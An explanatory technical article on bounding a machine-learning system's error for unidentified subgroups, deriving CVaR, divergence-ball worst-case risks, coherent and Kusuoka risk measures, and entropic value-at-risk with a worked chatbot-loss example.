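# Worst-case guarantees for unknown subgroups: divergence balls and tail risk

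## What is a guarantee for unknown subgroups?

A guarantee for unknown subgroups is an upper limit on a machine-learning system's average error within every sufficiently large group of its users or inputs, including groups that nobody has identified. The idea comes from statistics and optimisation. It matters because developers mostly train and judge their systems by the average error over all cases, which can be low even when the system serves a minority badly.

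Speech recognition is the usual example. Suppose a recogniser gets 5% of words wrong in 97% of the speech it receives and 30% wrong in the other 3%, which comes from people with an accent that the data doesn't label. The overall error rate is 5.75%. Cutting the majority's rate from 5% to 4% would lower the overall rate by 0.97 of a point, while removing every minority error would lower it by only 0.9. A team that works on the average therefore has little reason to look for the accent and, without labels, cannot directly compute its error rate. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) called this combination of high overall accuracy and low minority accuracy "representation disparity".

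In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in 16 speech recognisers released between 2021 and 2025, which they tested on English speech in many accents. Error rates on mainstream US English were often close to zero. The average gap between the standard accent and the worst-served accent in the same dataset ranged from 9 percentage points (Irish against southern British English) to 26 (Vietnamese-accented against mainstream US English). The gap shrank significantly over the years in only two of the eight datasets, and in one of those it widened again with the latest releases. Metzger and colleagues could measure these gaps because they chose data with accent labels. They began with 39 candidate datasets and ended with four source collections, partly because some candidates lacked accent labels.

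Even with group labels, it is hard to know in advance which group a model will do worst on. In *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025), four commercial speech recognisers had a mean word error rate of 15% for Caucasian American speakers and between 20% and 23% for African American, ChicanX and Yakama speakers. But Google's system did worst on African American speakers and IBM's on ChicanX speakers.

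### Subgroups as parts of a distribution

The *base distribution*, P, is the distribution of cases that the training or test data come from. A case might be a spoken sentence, a patient's record or a conversation with a chatbot. The *loss* is a number that measures how badly the system did on one case, and the *average loss* is its mean over P. Most training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which looks for the model with the lowest average loss on the training data.

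Suppose P consists of 1,000 conversations with a chatbot. A grader gives 900 of them a loss of 0.1, another 80 a loss of 0.5, and the last 20 a loss of 1.0. The losses add up to 90 + 40 + 20 = 150, so the average loss is 0.15.

A *subgroup of mass α* is a part of P that makes up a fraction α of it. Write Q for the distribution of cases inside the subgroup. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, define the subgroups of mass at least α as all the Q for which

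P = aQ + (1 − a)Q′, with a ≥ α,

where Q′ is the distribution of everything else. In other words, one can produce a case from P by tossing a coin that lands heads with probability a, then taking a case from Q on heads and from Q′ on tails.

A subgroup of mass at least α can also be described by its *density ratio*, which is easier to work with. The density ratio L = dQ/dP is how many times as likely a case is under Q as under P. Duchi and Namkoong (2018) note in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* that Q is a subgroup of mass at least α exactly when L never exceeds 1/α.

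Suppose first that P = aQ + (1 − a)Q′ with a ≥ α. For any set A of cases, P(A) is at least aQ(A), because the Q′ part cannot be negative. Hence Q(A) is at most P(A)/a, which is at most P(A)/α, and the density ratio stays at or below 1/α. For the other direction, suppose the ratio never exceeds 1/α, with α below 1. Set Q′ = (P − αQ)/(1 − α). The ceiling on the ratio means that αQ(A) never exceeds P(A), so Q′ gives no set a negative probability, and its total probability is (1 − α)/(1 − α) = 1. So Q′ is a genuine distribution, and P = αQ + (1 − α)Q′ as required. (If α is 1, the ratio cannot exceed 1 anywhere and must average 1 over P, so Q is P itself.)

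The ceiling means that a group making up a twentieth of all users can have a given kind of case at up to 20 times the overall rate. It reaches that limit only if every case of that kind is in the group.

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 conversations come from speakers of one dialect: 20 with loss 0.1, 20 with loss 0.5 and 10 with loss 1.0. Their average loss is 22/50 = 0.44, almost three times the overall average. At each loss level, the group compares with P as follows.

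| Loss | Share of P | Share of the dialect group | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 40% | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 8% | 40% | 5 |
| 1.0 | 2% | 20% | 10 |

All three ratios are below the ceiling of 20 for a group of mass 0.05. Weighting each loss by its density ratio and averaging over P gives the group's average loss again: 0.9 × 0.44 × 0.1 + 0.08 × 5 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 10 × 1.0 = 0.44. In symbols, E_Q[loss] = E_P[L × loss], so one can study subgroups by changing the weights on the cases one already has.

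The definition does not restrict how cases come to belong to the subgroup. The quantity αL is the probability that a case belongs to it, and this can be strictly between 0 and 1. For example, someone could form a subgroup at random by selecting each of the 900 good conversations with probability 1/45, each of the 80 middling ones with probability 1/4 and each of the 20 bad ones with probability 1/2. This subgroup would contain 50 conversations on average, with the density ratios in the table and an expected loss of 0.44 per selected conversation. An analyst who has the losses but no dialect labels cannot distinguish the random subgroup from the dialect subgroup, so a guarantee that needs no labels has to cover both.

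### Divergence balls and worst-case risk

A ceiling on the density ratio is one way of limiting how far Q may stray from P. An *f-divergence* is a more general one. Choose a convex function f with f(1) = 0 and define

D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[f(dQ/dP)].

If Q equals P, the density ratio is 1 everywhere and the divergence is zero. As the ratio moves away from 1 the divergence tends to grow, and the choice of f settles which departures count most. Three choices are common:

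- The chi-square divergence, with f(t) = (t − 1)², is the average squared distance of the density ratio from 1, and for the ratios in the table it comes to 3.18.
- The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, with f(t) = t log t − t + 1, is the average logarithm of the density ratio over cases from Q, here 0.78 with natural logarithms.
- The total-variation distance, with f(t) = |t − 1|/2, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of cases, here 0.5, since conversations with a loss of 0.5 or more make up 60% of the dialect group and 10% of P.

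Duchi and Namkoong put a factor of one half in front of the chi-square divergence, so a radius of 1 in their notation is a radius of 2 in the notation above.

The *divergence ball* of radius ρ around P is the set of all distributions Q whose divergence from P is at most ρ. The *worst-case risk* is the largest average loss under any distribution in a given set, such as a ball. One can picture an opponent who sees every loss and reweights the cases to make the average as bad as possible, while keeping the divergence from P at most ρ. *Distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO) trains a model to keep this worst-case risk low, instead of the plain average loss.

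The subgroups of mass at least α also form a divergence ball. Duchi and Namkoong obtain it by setting f to zero for ratios between 0 and 1/α and to infinity for larger ratios. The opponent can then use any weights up to 1/α without penalty, but no larger ones.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee can now be put exactly. Fix a system, a base distribution P and a smallest mass α. Then there is a number B such that

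E_Q[loss] ≤ B for every Q with dQ/dP ≤ 1/α.

A guarantee for unknown subgroups is a bound B on the average loss of every subgroup that makes up at least a fraction α of the distribution P. The same bound holds for subgroups that overlap and for those that someone thinks of only after the test. The smallest such B is the worst-case risk over these subgroups, and it equals the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level α, the mean loss of the worst α fraction of cases. Computing it requires the losses under P but no group labels.

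The bound B applies only to a fixed system and a fixed distribution P. Retraining the system changes its losses and therefore B, and a change in users changes P. A group smaller than α may have an average loss above B. Individual members of a group that meets the bound may also have losses above B. The dialect group, for example, has an average loss of 0.44 but includes ten conversations with a loss of 1.0.

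To choose α, Li and colleagues suggest starting from the smallest group one already knows to care about. In their data on doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, the least represented racial group among patients aged 50 or over made up 5% of the total, so they set α at 5%. The bound then covers every other group of that size. Alternatively, one can fix the highest acceptable loss and find the smallest α at which the bound still meets it. A system that passes only at a large α is failing a sizeable part of its users, but one cannot tell from α alone which part.

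A bound on every single input is much stricter than a subgroup bound. In the chatbot example the lowest such bound is 1.0, and it would still be 1.0 if 999 of the 1,000 conversations had gone perfectly and one had scored 1.0. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey of the field, write that optimising for the worst input treats all the inputs in the chosen set alike, however improbable, and that the resulting decisions can be too conservative to use. A subgroup bound takes probabilities into account, so one terrible conversation in a thousand can make up at most a fiftieth of a subgroup of mass 0.05.

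The other closely related guarantee is a list of named groups with a bound for each. Most audits produce such a list, but it can miss a badly served group even when it looks sensible. Suppose the 1,000 conversations divide evenly by age (young and old) and by region (north and south), with 250 in each combination. Young northerners and old southerners have a loss of 0.1 in every conversation, and the other two combinations share the 100 worse conversations equally, so each of those two has an average loss of 0.2. The young, the old, the north and the south still each average 0.15, so an audit by age and by region separately would find no difference between the groups. Li and colleagues show something similar in the warfarin data, where the dosing model's errors vary far more across combinations of age and race than across either attribute alone.

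A subgroup bound at α = 0.25 covers all four combinations without anyone having to identify them. But it also covers the lottery described earlier and every other arbitrary collection of bad cases, so B may be well above the loss of any group that a person would recognise. Hashimoto and colleagues expect their version of the bound to be tight when all the members of a group suffer about the same loss, and loosest when α is small and a group that does well on average contains a few very bad cases.

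### Where the idea came from

The mathematics is older than its use in machine learning. Kuhn and colleagues trace it to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. He looked for the order that does best under the worst demand distribution with that mean and variance. In 1973 Allen Soyster proposed a version without probabilities, in which a decision must still work for the worst input in a set. This approach, robust optimisation, was mostly neglected until the late 1990s.

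Work on financial risk led to the same idea. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four properties that a sensible measure of financial risk should have, and called measures with these properties coherent. Their work and later work by Delbaen imply that, under a mild technical condition, every coherent measure, including CVaR, is a worst-case average over some set of distributions. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, gave a practical method for choosing a portfolio that minimises CVaR, and remarked that the method could also be used outside finance.

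Balls around the observed data came into wide use after 2013, when Aharon Ben-Tal and colleagues built them from f-divergences. In much of that work, the ball represented the uncertainty from a finite sample, so its radius shrank as data accumulated. Duchi and Namkoong kept the radius fixed because they wanted protection against a population that differs from P, or against a hidden part of P, and more data from P doesn't remove either risk.

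Hashimoto and colleagues turned this into a proposal for fairness without demographic data. They assumed that users come from several groups whose number, sizes and membership are unknown, and proved that the worst-case risk over a large enough chi-square ball is an upper bound on every group's loss. The radius depends only on a lower limit for the size of the smallest group. They also considered how a group's loss can grow over time. Badly served users tend to leave, so the next model trains on fewer of them and the group does worse still. They cited John Rawls's difference principle, which judges an arrangement by how the worst-off group fares, as a moral basis for the proposal.

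They tested their proposed method on a text autocomplete task and warned that it was unsuitable for high-stakes decisions about loans, criminality or admissions, because the minority it implicitly protects may differ from the groups known to have suffered from historical and social bias. Li and colleagues later used the same kind of bound for testing instead of training. Their test applies to a finished model however its developers trained it, including with ERM, and can inform the decision whether to deploy it.

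## Why does the worst subgroup of a given size equal the tail of the losses?

The worst possible subgroup of 50 from the 1,000 chatbot conversations contains the 20 with a loss of 1.0 and any 30 of the 80 with a loss of 0.5. Its average loss is (20 + 15)/50 = 0.70, and no other choice of 50 has a higher average. So the worst subgroup of mass 5% is the worst 5% of the losses. The proof below uses three equivalent forms of CVaR to extend this reasoning to larger groups, groups with randomized membership, and distributions that can't be written out as a list.

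### Three forms of CVaR

The first form is the definition already given, the mean loss of the worst α fraction of cases. In the chatbot example it is 0.60 at α = 10%, where the worst 100 conversations have a total loss of 20 + 40 = 60. It is 0.70 at 5% and 1.0 at 1%. (Papers on finance usually count the level from the other end, so their 95% CVaR is the CVaR at α = 5% here.)

The second form averages quantiles. Write q(u) for the u-quantile of the losses, the smallest value that at least a fraction u of cases do not exceed. Then

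CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫₀^α q(1 − t) dt.

At α = 5%, the quantile q(1 − t) is 1.0 for t below 2% and 0.5 for t from 2% to 5%. The integral is 0.02 × 1.0 + 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.035, and dividing by 0.05 gives 0.70 again.

The third form looks less natural. Choose a threshold η, and write (x)₊ for x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Then

CVaR_α = the smallest value, over all η, of η + E[(loss − η)₊]/α.

At α = 5%, a threshold of η = 0.4 gives a total of 0.80, η = 0.5 gives 0.70 and η = 0.6 gives 0.76. The minimum is at 0.5, the 95% quantile. Raising η by a small amount ε increases the first term by ε and reduces the second by about ε × P(loss > η)/α. The total therefore falls as long as more than a fraction α of cases have losses above η, and stops falling at the (1 − α)-quantile. With η at that quantile, E[(loss − η)₊]/α is the average amount by which losses in the worst α fraction of cases exceed η.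 Adding η gives the mean loss of those cases, so the third form agrees with the first.

Rockafellar and Uryasev first proved this formula for continuous loss distributions. They extended it in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002) to every loss distribution with a finite mean, including the discrete ones that come from finite samples. The formula contains only an ordinary average and one extra number, η, so we can minimize CVaR by searching over the model's parameters and η together, without first finding the worst cases for each candidate model. If the loss is convex in the parameters, the joint problem is convex too, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

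### Why the quantile alone is not enough

The best threshold η is called the *value-at-risk* (VaR) at level α. It is the (1 − α)-quantile of the losses, so at most a fraction α of cases have a higher loss. For the chatbot, the VaR at 5% is 0.5. Regulators had written VaR into financial rules well before CVaR became common.

VaR does not depend on how large the losses beyond it are. If the 20 worst conversations each had a loss of 10 instead of 1.0, the VaR at 5% would still be 0.5, but the CVaR would rise from 0.70 to (200 + 15)/50 = 4.3. Limiting VaR therefore limits how many cases go badly wrong, but it does not protect a group made up of those cases.

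VaR can also jump when the level changes only slightly. The chatbot's VaR is 0.1 at α = 10%, since exactly 90% of conversations have a loss of 0.1. At α = 9.9%, VaR is 0.5, while CVaR rises only from 0.600 to 0.601. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that CVaR always changes continuously with the level.

Averaging the losses beyond the VaR can give the wrong CVaR when losses are tied. Averaging every loss of at least 0.5 takes in 100 conversations and gives 0.60, while averaging only the losses above 0.5 takes in 20 and gives 1.0. Neither figure is the CVaR at 5%, and 0.60 is not even a valid bound, because the group of 50 at the start of this section averages 0.70. Test scores often take only a few values, so ties at the quantile are common, and a script that averages every loss at or above the VaR can report a false guarantee.

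The fix is to count only enough of the tied cases to reach the fraction α, here 30 of the 80.

### The proof

Take any subgroup of mass at least α. Its density ratio L is never negative, never exceeds 1/α and averages 1 over P. Now choose any threshold η. With every expectation on the right taken over P,

E_Q[loss] = E[L × loss]

= η + E[L × (loss − η)]

≤ η + E[L × (loss − η)₊]

≤ η + E[(loss − η)₊]/α.

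The second line subtracts η inside the expectation and adds it back outside, which changes nothing because L averages 1. The third line replaces negative values of loss − η with zero, which cannot lower the total. The last line replaces L with its upper bound.

This holds for every η, and the smallest value of the last line over η is CVaR_α. So no subgroup of mass at least α, including one formed by lottery, has an average loss above CVaR_α.

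It remains to find a subgroup that reaches the bound. Set η to the (1 − α)-quantile. The third line loses nothing if L is 0 wherever the loss is below η, and the last line loses nothing if L is 1/α wherever the loss is above η. Cases with a loss of exactly η contribute zero to both lines, so their L can take any value between 0 and 1/α. One picks the value that brings the average of L to 1:

L = (1 − P(loss > η)/α) / P(loss = η) on the tied cases.

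If no cases are tied at η, then exactly a fraction α lie above it and nothing needs splitting.

For the chatbot at α = 5%, L is 20 on the 20 worst conversations. These make up 2% of P, so they contribute 0.4 to the required average of 1. The remaining 0.6 comes from the 80 conversations tied at a loss of 0.5, which make up 8% of P, so L is 0.6/0.08 = 7.5 there. A case belongs to the subgroup with probability αL, which is 37.5% for each tied conversation, so the subgroup includes 30 of the 80 on average. Choosing any 30 of them and leaving out the other 50 gives the same average loss, 0.70. The worst subgroup is therefore often not unique, and a developer who reads the worst 5% of cases is looking at one of several candidates.

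The same two inequalities show why a real group may do much better than the bound. The dialect group from the previous section has a mean loss of 0.44, which is 0.26 below the CVaR at 5%. Of that gap, 0.16 comes from the third line, because 20 of the 50 dialect conversations went well. The other 0.10 comes from the last line, because ten of the 20 worst conversations belong to people outside the group. The bound is tight only if the group contains all the worst cases and no good ones.

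### The set of subgroups as a divergence ball

The ceiling on L corresponds to a standard divergence. The *Rényi divergence* of order k, for k above 1, is

D_k(Q‖P) = (1/(k − 1)) log E_P[L^k].

Raising L to a higher power gives more weight to the cases where Q most exceeds P. For the dialect group's losses, the divergence is 1.43 at order 2 and approaches log 10 = 2.30 as the order k grows, where 10 is the largest density ratio in the group's table. At infinite order, the divergence depends only on the largest density ratio and equals its logarithm.

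Therefore, L ≤ 1/α is equivalent to D_∞(Q‖P) ≤ log(1/α). Duchi and Namkoong note that the subgroups of mass at least α are exactly the Rényi ball of infinite order with radius log(1/α). The radius is 2.30 for α = 10% and 3.00 for α = 5%.

The dialect group makes up only 5% of conversations, but its distribution of losses lies on the edge of the 10% ball. One could choose 100 of the 1,000 conversations with the same mix of losses: 40 good, 40 middling and 20 bad. The lower bound of 0.60 therefore already applies to the group. But an analyst would need to know the group's losses to see this, and would then no longer need a bound.

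### The curve of CVaR against α

One value of α gives one bound. The whole curve is more informative, and takes no extra data.

| α | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| 25% | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.60 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 2% | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 1.0 | 1.00 |

At α = 100%, the CVaR is the plain average, 0.15. As α shrinks, the CVaR never falls, because the opponent can concentrate on fewer and worse cases. In the limit, it reaches the largest loss that occurs with positive probability. For the chatbot, the CVaR is 0.1 + 0.05/α for α from 100% down to 10%, 0.5 + 0.01/α from 10% down to 2%, and 1.0 below 2%.

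Two systems' CVaR curves can cross. Suppose a second chatbot has a loss of 0.2 in every conversation. Its average loss is higher than the first chatbot's 0.15, but its CVaR is 0.2 at every level α, so the curves cross at α = 50%, where the first chatbot's CVaR is also 0.2. For any smaller α, the second chatbot's bound is lower.

The curve also gives the smallest α at which the CVaR stays within an acceptable loss. Li and colleagues call this α* and treat it as a certificate of robustness. If the acceptable loss is 0.30, the first chatbot has α* = 25%, so every subgroup that makes up at least a quarter of conversations averages 0.30 or less. At any smaller size, some subgroup averages more. The second chatbot has α* = 0. If the acceptable loss is below the overall average, no α meets it and the system has no certificate.

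An α* of 25% means that the average loss in the worst quarter of conversations equals the acceptable limit, here 0.30. For the first chatbot, that quarter consists of the 100 conversations with a loss above 0.30, which are 10% of the total, and 150 good ones. The losses in the 100 bad conversations are high enough to bring the average up to the limit. The fraction of cases above the acceptable loss cannot exceed α*, but it may be much smaller. Li and colleagues define α* for subgroups defined by recorded attributes, such as age, which makes it harder to estimate than it is here.

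### Groups smaller than α

A CVaR at 5% still limits what can happen to a group of 4%, though only loosely. Suppose losses are never negative, and take a group of mass g, smaller than α, with mean loss m. Add other cases to it until it has mass α. Since the added cases have losses of zero or more, the enlarged group has a mean loss of at least (g/α)m. The enlarged group has mass α, so its mean is also at most CVaR_α. Hence

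m ≤ (α/g) × CVaR_α,

and m cannot exceed the largest possible loss either.

If the CVaR at α = 5% is 0.70, a 4% group has a mean loss of at most 1.25 × 0.70 = 0.875. For a 1% group, the formula gives a bound of 3.5, which is useless when no loss can exceed 1.0. The bound is below 1.0 only for groups larger than 3.5%, so the CVaR at 5% gives no useful guarantee for smaller groups.

A low CVaR at 5% gives only a limited guarantee for smaller groups. Suppose a system fails completely, with a loss of 1.0, in 1% of cases and has zero loss in the rest. Its CVaR at 5% is 0.2. By the formula, a group of 1% could have a mean loss as high as 5 × 0.2 = 1.0, and the failing cases form exactly such a group. Improving the formula would therefore require more information about the losses.

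If the losses are available, computing the CVaR at g directly is better than using the formula. For the chatbot at g = 4%, the CVaR is 0.75, well below the formula's 0.875. The formula is for readers of a report that gives the CVaR at only one level. If the smallest group that matters is 1% of users, 5% is the wrong level at which to report the CVaR.

### Coherent risk measures

CVaR is one of many ways to turn a distribution of losses into a single number. The four conditions that Artzner and colleagues set for a coherent measure ρ, restated for losses, are:

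- Monotonicity: if X is at most Y in every case, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y).
- Translation: adding a constant c to every loss adds c to ρ.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every loss by a positive number multiplies ρ by the same number.
- Subadditivity: ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y).

VaR fails the last condition. Suppose a grader gives each conversation one loss for false statements and another for rudeness. The first loss is 1 in 4% of conversations, the second is 1 in a different 4%, and all other losses are zero. The VaR at 5% is zero for each kind of loss, but 8% of conversations have a combined loss of 1, so the VaR of the sum is 1. Two teams could therefore each meet a VaR target of zero while their combined product misses it. The CVaR at 5% is 0.8 for each kind of loss and 1.0 for the sum, which is within the limit of 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. Rockafellar and Uryasev point out that the shortcut averages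 from earlier, which handle ties wrongly, are not coherent either.

The worst-case risk over any set of distributions is coherent. Each average E_Q[loss] satisfies the first three conditions, and so does the largest of several averages. Subadditivity holds because, under the distribution that is worst for X + Y, the average of X is at most ρ(X) and the average of Y is at most ρ(Y).

Conversely, when the list of cases is finite, any ρ with these four properties is a worst-case average over a set of distributions. Subadditivity and homogeneity make ρ a convex function whose graph is a cone, so at each point it equals the largest of the linear functions that lie below it. Each linear function assigns a weight to every case. Monotonicity makes the weights nonnegative, and the translation condition makes them add up to 1, so they are probabilities. For infinitely many cases, Delbaen's result also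 needs a continuity condition called the Fatou property, which requires that when bounded losses converge to a limit, the risk of the limit is no higher than the limit of the risks.

Anyone who picks a coherent measure of tail performance also implicitly picks a set of hypothetical populations. For CVaR, the set consists of the subgroups of mass at least α, which people can discuss without knowing the mathematics. For other measures, the set may be much harder to describe.

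### The Kusuoka representation

Some coherent measures need group labels. One example is the largest of the average losses for the young, the old, northerners and southerners, which is coherent because it is a worst case over four distributions. If all 100 of the worse conversations came from the young, this measure would rise from 0.15 to 0.20 even though the list of losses stayed the same. A measure that needs no labels has to be *law-invariant*, meaning it depends only on how the losses are distributed, not on whose they are.

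Kusuoka (2001), in *On Law Invariant Coherent Risk Measures*, showed that all such measures are made out of CVaRs. Suppose no single case has positive probability, so that one can always split a group further. Then ρ is coherent, law-invariant and has the Fatou property exactly when

ρ(loss) = the largest value, over m in some set M, of ∫ CVaR_a m(da),

where each m is a probability distribution over levels a between 0 and 1. Each m is a recipe for mixing CVaRs, and ρ takes the worst recipe in the set. Duchi and Namkoong describe this as drawing a subgroup size at random and then measuring the loss of the worst subgroup of at least that size.

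The proof uses sorting. Suppose the set of distributions behind ρ contains one with density ratio L. Because ρ does not depend on which case has which loss, the opponent may rearrange the values of L among the cases. The most damaging arrangement puts the largest values of L on the largest losses. The resulting weight rises with the loss, and one can build any such weight by adding steps together. A step of height 1/a on the worst fraction a of cases contributes the CVaR at level a.

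The dialect group again supplies the numbers. Its density ratios are 0.44, 5 and 10, and they already rise with the loss. One can stack them as 0.44 on every conversation, a further 4.56 on the worst 10%, and a further 5 on the worst 2%. Multiplying each height by the fraction it covers gives mixing weights of 0.444, 0.456 and 0.100, which add up to 1. The mixture is

0.444 × 0.15 + 0.456 × 0.60 + 0.100 × 1.0 = 0.44,

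where 0.15, 0.60 and 1.0 are the CVaRs at 100%, 10% and 2%. This is the group's mean loss. The chi-square and KL balls also give law-invariant measures, so their worst-case risks are mixtures of this kind too.

The set M is not unique, since one can always add recipes that never come out worst. Pichler and Shapiro proved in *Uniqueness of Kusuoka Representations* (2012) that every representation reduces to a single minimal one. For CVaR at level α, the minimal set contains one recipe, which puts all its weight on α.

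The assumption about splitting cases matters because the representation may fail when single cases have positive probability, as they do in any finite list (*Kusuoka representations of coherent risk measures in general probability spaces*, 2015). For example, suppose there are two cases, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, and let ρ be the unweighted average of their losses. This ρ is coherent, and it is law-invariant because two different assignments of losses never have the same distribution here. If the first case has loss 0 and the second has loss 1, then ρ is 1/2, while the mean is 2/3. Every CVaR is at least the mean, so no mixture of CVaRs can equal ρ.

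When the representation does hold, it gives a reason to prefer CVaR to other tail measures. Kusuoka proved that CVaR at level α is the smallest coherent measure that is law-invariant, and so needs no labels, and never falls below the VaR at the same level. The proof tests the measure on a loss that is 1 in slightly more than a fraction α of cases and 0 elsewhere. The VaR is then 1, so the measure must be at least 1. But the CVaR of this loss drops below 1 at any level noticeably above α, so a mixture of CVaRs can reach 1 only by putting practically all its weight on levels of about α or less. Every loss has a CVaR at those levels at least as high as at α, so the measure must be at least as high as the CVaR at α.

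## What do other divergence balls promise about subgroups?

Robust training methods often minimise the worst-case risk over a chi-square or Kullback–Leibler (KL) ball rather than over subgroups of a chosen mass. A bound on that risk holds for every subgroup inside the ball. To apply it to all subgroups of mass α, we need to know how large the radius must be to include them.

### Converting mass to radius

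Suppose Q is a subgroup of mass at least α. Its density ratio L lies between 0 and 1/α and averages 1 over P. A convex function never rises above the straight line between its values at the two ends of an interval, so

f(L) ≤ (1 − αL) f(0) + αL f(1/α).

Averaging both sides over P gives

D_f(Q‖P) ≤ (1 − α) f(0) + α f(1/α).

A group that makes up exactly α of P has L = 1/α for its members and L = 0 for everyone else. Its divergence equals the right-hand side, so no smaller radius would contain it. For the three common divergences the formula gives these radii:

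| Divergence | f(t) | Radius for mass α | At α = 5% | Smallest mass that radius ρ covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | (t − 1)² | 1/α − 1 | 19 | 1/(1 + ρ) |
| KL | t log t − t + 1 | log(1/α) | 3.00 | e^(−ρ) |
| Total variation | \|t − 1\|/2 | 1 − α | 0.95 | 1 − ρ |

The dialect group's chi-square divergence was only 3.18 when computed from losses alone. Over individual conversations, any group of 50 out of 1,000 has a density ratio of 20 on its members and 0 elsewhere, so its divergence is exactly 19.

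The chi-square ball in the table lies inside the KL ball. Because the logarithm is concave,

KL = E_Q[log L] ≤ log E_Q[L] = log E_P[L²] = log(1 + chi-square).

If the chi-square divergence is at most 1/α − 1, the KL divergence is at most log(1/α). The subgroups of mass α form a Rényi divergence ball of order infinity, the chi-square ball has order 2, and the KL ball has order 1 (as a limit). All three have radius log(1/α). At a fixed radius, a lower order gives a larger ball, so the worst-case risk stays the same or rises from CVaR to chi-square to KL.

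Total variation does not fit into this chain. Suppose P gives two outcomes the probabilities 0.225 and 0.775, and Q swaps them. The KL divergence is 0.68, just inside the radius of 0.69 for α = 50%, but the total-variation distance is 0.55, outside the radius of 0.5.

### Computing the worst case

The proof for CVaR used the ceiling on L. A general ball has no ceiling, but it has a limited budget of divergence. Take any number η and any positive number λ. For every Q in the ball of radius ρ,

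E_Q[loss] = η + E[L(loss − η)]

≤ η + λρ + E[L(loss − η) − λf(L)]

≤ η + λρ + E[λ f\*((loss − η)/λ)],

where f\*(s) is the largest value of st − f(t) over t ≥ 0. The second line adds λ(ρ − E[f(L)]), which is never negative inside the ball. The third line lets L take the most damaging value separately in each case. One can think of λ as the price that the opponent pays for each unit of divergence.

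The worst-case risk equals the smallest value of the last line over λ and η, a result that Duchi and Namkoong credit to Ben-Tal and colleagues and to Shapiro. The search over distributions therefore reduces to a search over two numbers, however many cases there are. As with CVaR, the joint problem is convex if the loss is convex.

Duchi and Namkoong work mostly with the *Cressie–Read family* of divergences, which has one parameter k, here above 1:

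f_k(t) = (t^k − kt + k − 1) / (k(k − 1)).

At k = 2 this is half the chi-square divergence as defined above. As k falls towards 1 it becomes the KL divergence. For this family they eliminate λ and find that the worst-case risk is

the smallest value, over η, of η + c × (E[(loss − η)₊^k\*])^(1/k\*),

with k\* = k/(k − 1) and c = (1 + k(k − 1)ρ)^(1/k). The expression after c is a *norm* of the excess losses: it raises them to the power k\*, averages them and takes the root.

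The upper bound follows from the first steps of the CVaR proof and Hölder's inequality, which bounds E[L(loss − η)₊] by (E[L^k])^(1/k) times that norm. Since L averages 1, E[L^k] equals 1 plus k(k − 1) times the divergence, which explains the constant c.

The conversion from mass to radius simplifies the formula. For subgroups of mass α the radius is (α^(1−k) − 1)/(k(k − 1)), and the worst-case risk becomes

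the smallest value, over η, of η + (E[(loss − η)₊^k\*]/α)^(1/k\*).

Setting k\* = 1 gives CVaR, and k\* = 2 gives the chi-square ball. For the chatbot at α = 5%, the best threshold for the chi-square ball is η = 0.4. The 80 middling conversations exceed it by 0.1 and the 20 worst by 0.6, so the mean squared excess is 0.08 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.36 = 0.008. Dividing by 0.05 gives 0.16, whose square root is 0.4. Adding this to η gives a bound of 0.80.

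### Where the extra weight goes

CVaR gives every case above the threshold the same density ratio. In the chi-square ball, the worst-case ratio is proportional to the loss's excess over its threshold η. In the KL ball, the ratio grows exponentially with the loss. In the total variation ball, the opponent takes probability from the mildest cases and puts all of it on the worst. The worst-case distributions for the chatbot at α = 5% are:

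| Set of distributions | Share with loss 0.1 | Share with loss 0.5 | Share with loss 1.0 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P itself | 90% | 8% | 2% | 0.15 |
| Subgroups of mass 5% | 0% | 60% | 40% | 0.70 |
| Chi-square, radius 19 | 0% | 40% | 60% | 0.80 |
| KL, radius 3.00 | 6% | 10% | 84% | 0.90 |
| Total variation, radius 0.95 | 0% | 3% | 97% | 0.985 |

The total-variation bound always equals (1 − α) times the largest loss plus α times the CVaR, so for small α it is close to the largest loss. Because the largest possible loss is 1.0, the bound is then almost uninformative. At α = 25%, where the CVaR is 0.30, the chi-square, KL and total-variation bounds are 0.43, 0.61 and 0.825.

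The bounds differ more when the extreme losses are larger. If the 20 worst conversations had a loss of 10 instead of 1.0, the CVaR at 5% would be 4.3, the chi-square bound 6.4 and the KL bound 8.7. If losses are unbounded, some of the bounds may not exist. CVaR requires only a finite mean, while the chi-square bound requires a finite variance. As Duchi and Namkoong note, the KL bound is finite only if the loss has a moment generating function, meaning that E[e^(t × loss)] is finite for some positive t. A squared prediction error with a heavy tail can violate this condition.

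### The KL case: entropic value-at-risk

For the KL divergence f\*(s) = e^s − 1, and one can solve for the best η exactly. Writing t for 1/λ and using the radius log(1/α), the worst-case risk is

the smallest value, over t > 0, of (log E[e^(t × loss)] + log(1/α))/t.

Amir Ahmadi-Javid introduced this quantity as the *entropic value-at-risk* (EVaR), as Delbaen (2015) recounts in *Remark on the Paper "Entropic Value-at-Risk"*. The same formula comes out of Chernoff's inequality, a standard limit on tail probabilities:

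P(loss ≥ x) ≤ e^(−tx) E[e^(t × loss)].

Setting the right-hand side to α and solving for x gives the expression above, so EVaR is the best upper bound on the value-at-risk that Chernoff's inequality can give. For the chatbot at 5%, the best t is about 7.1 and EVaR is 0.896, while the value-at-risk is 0.5.

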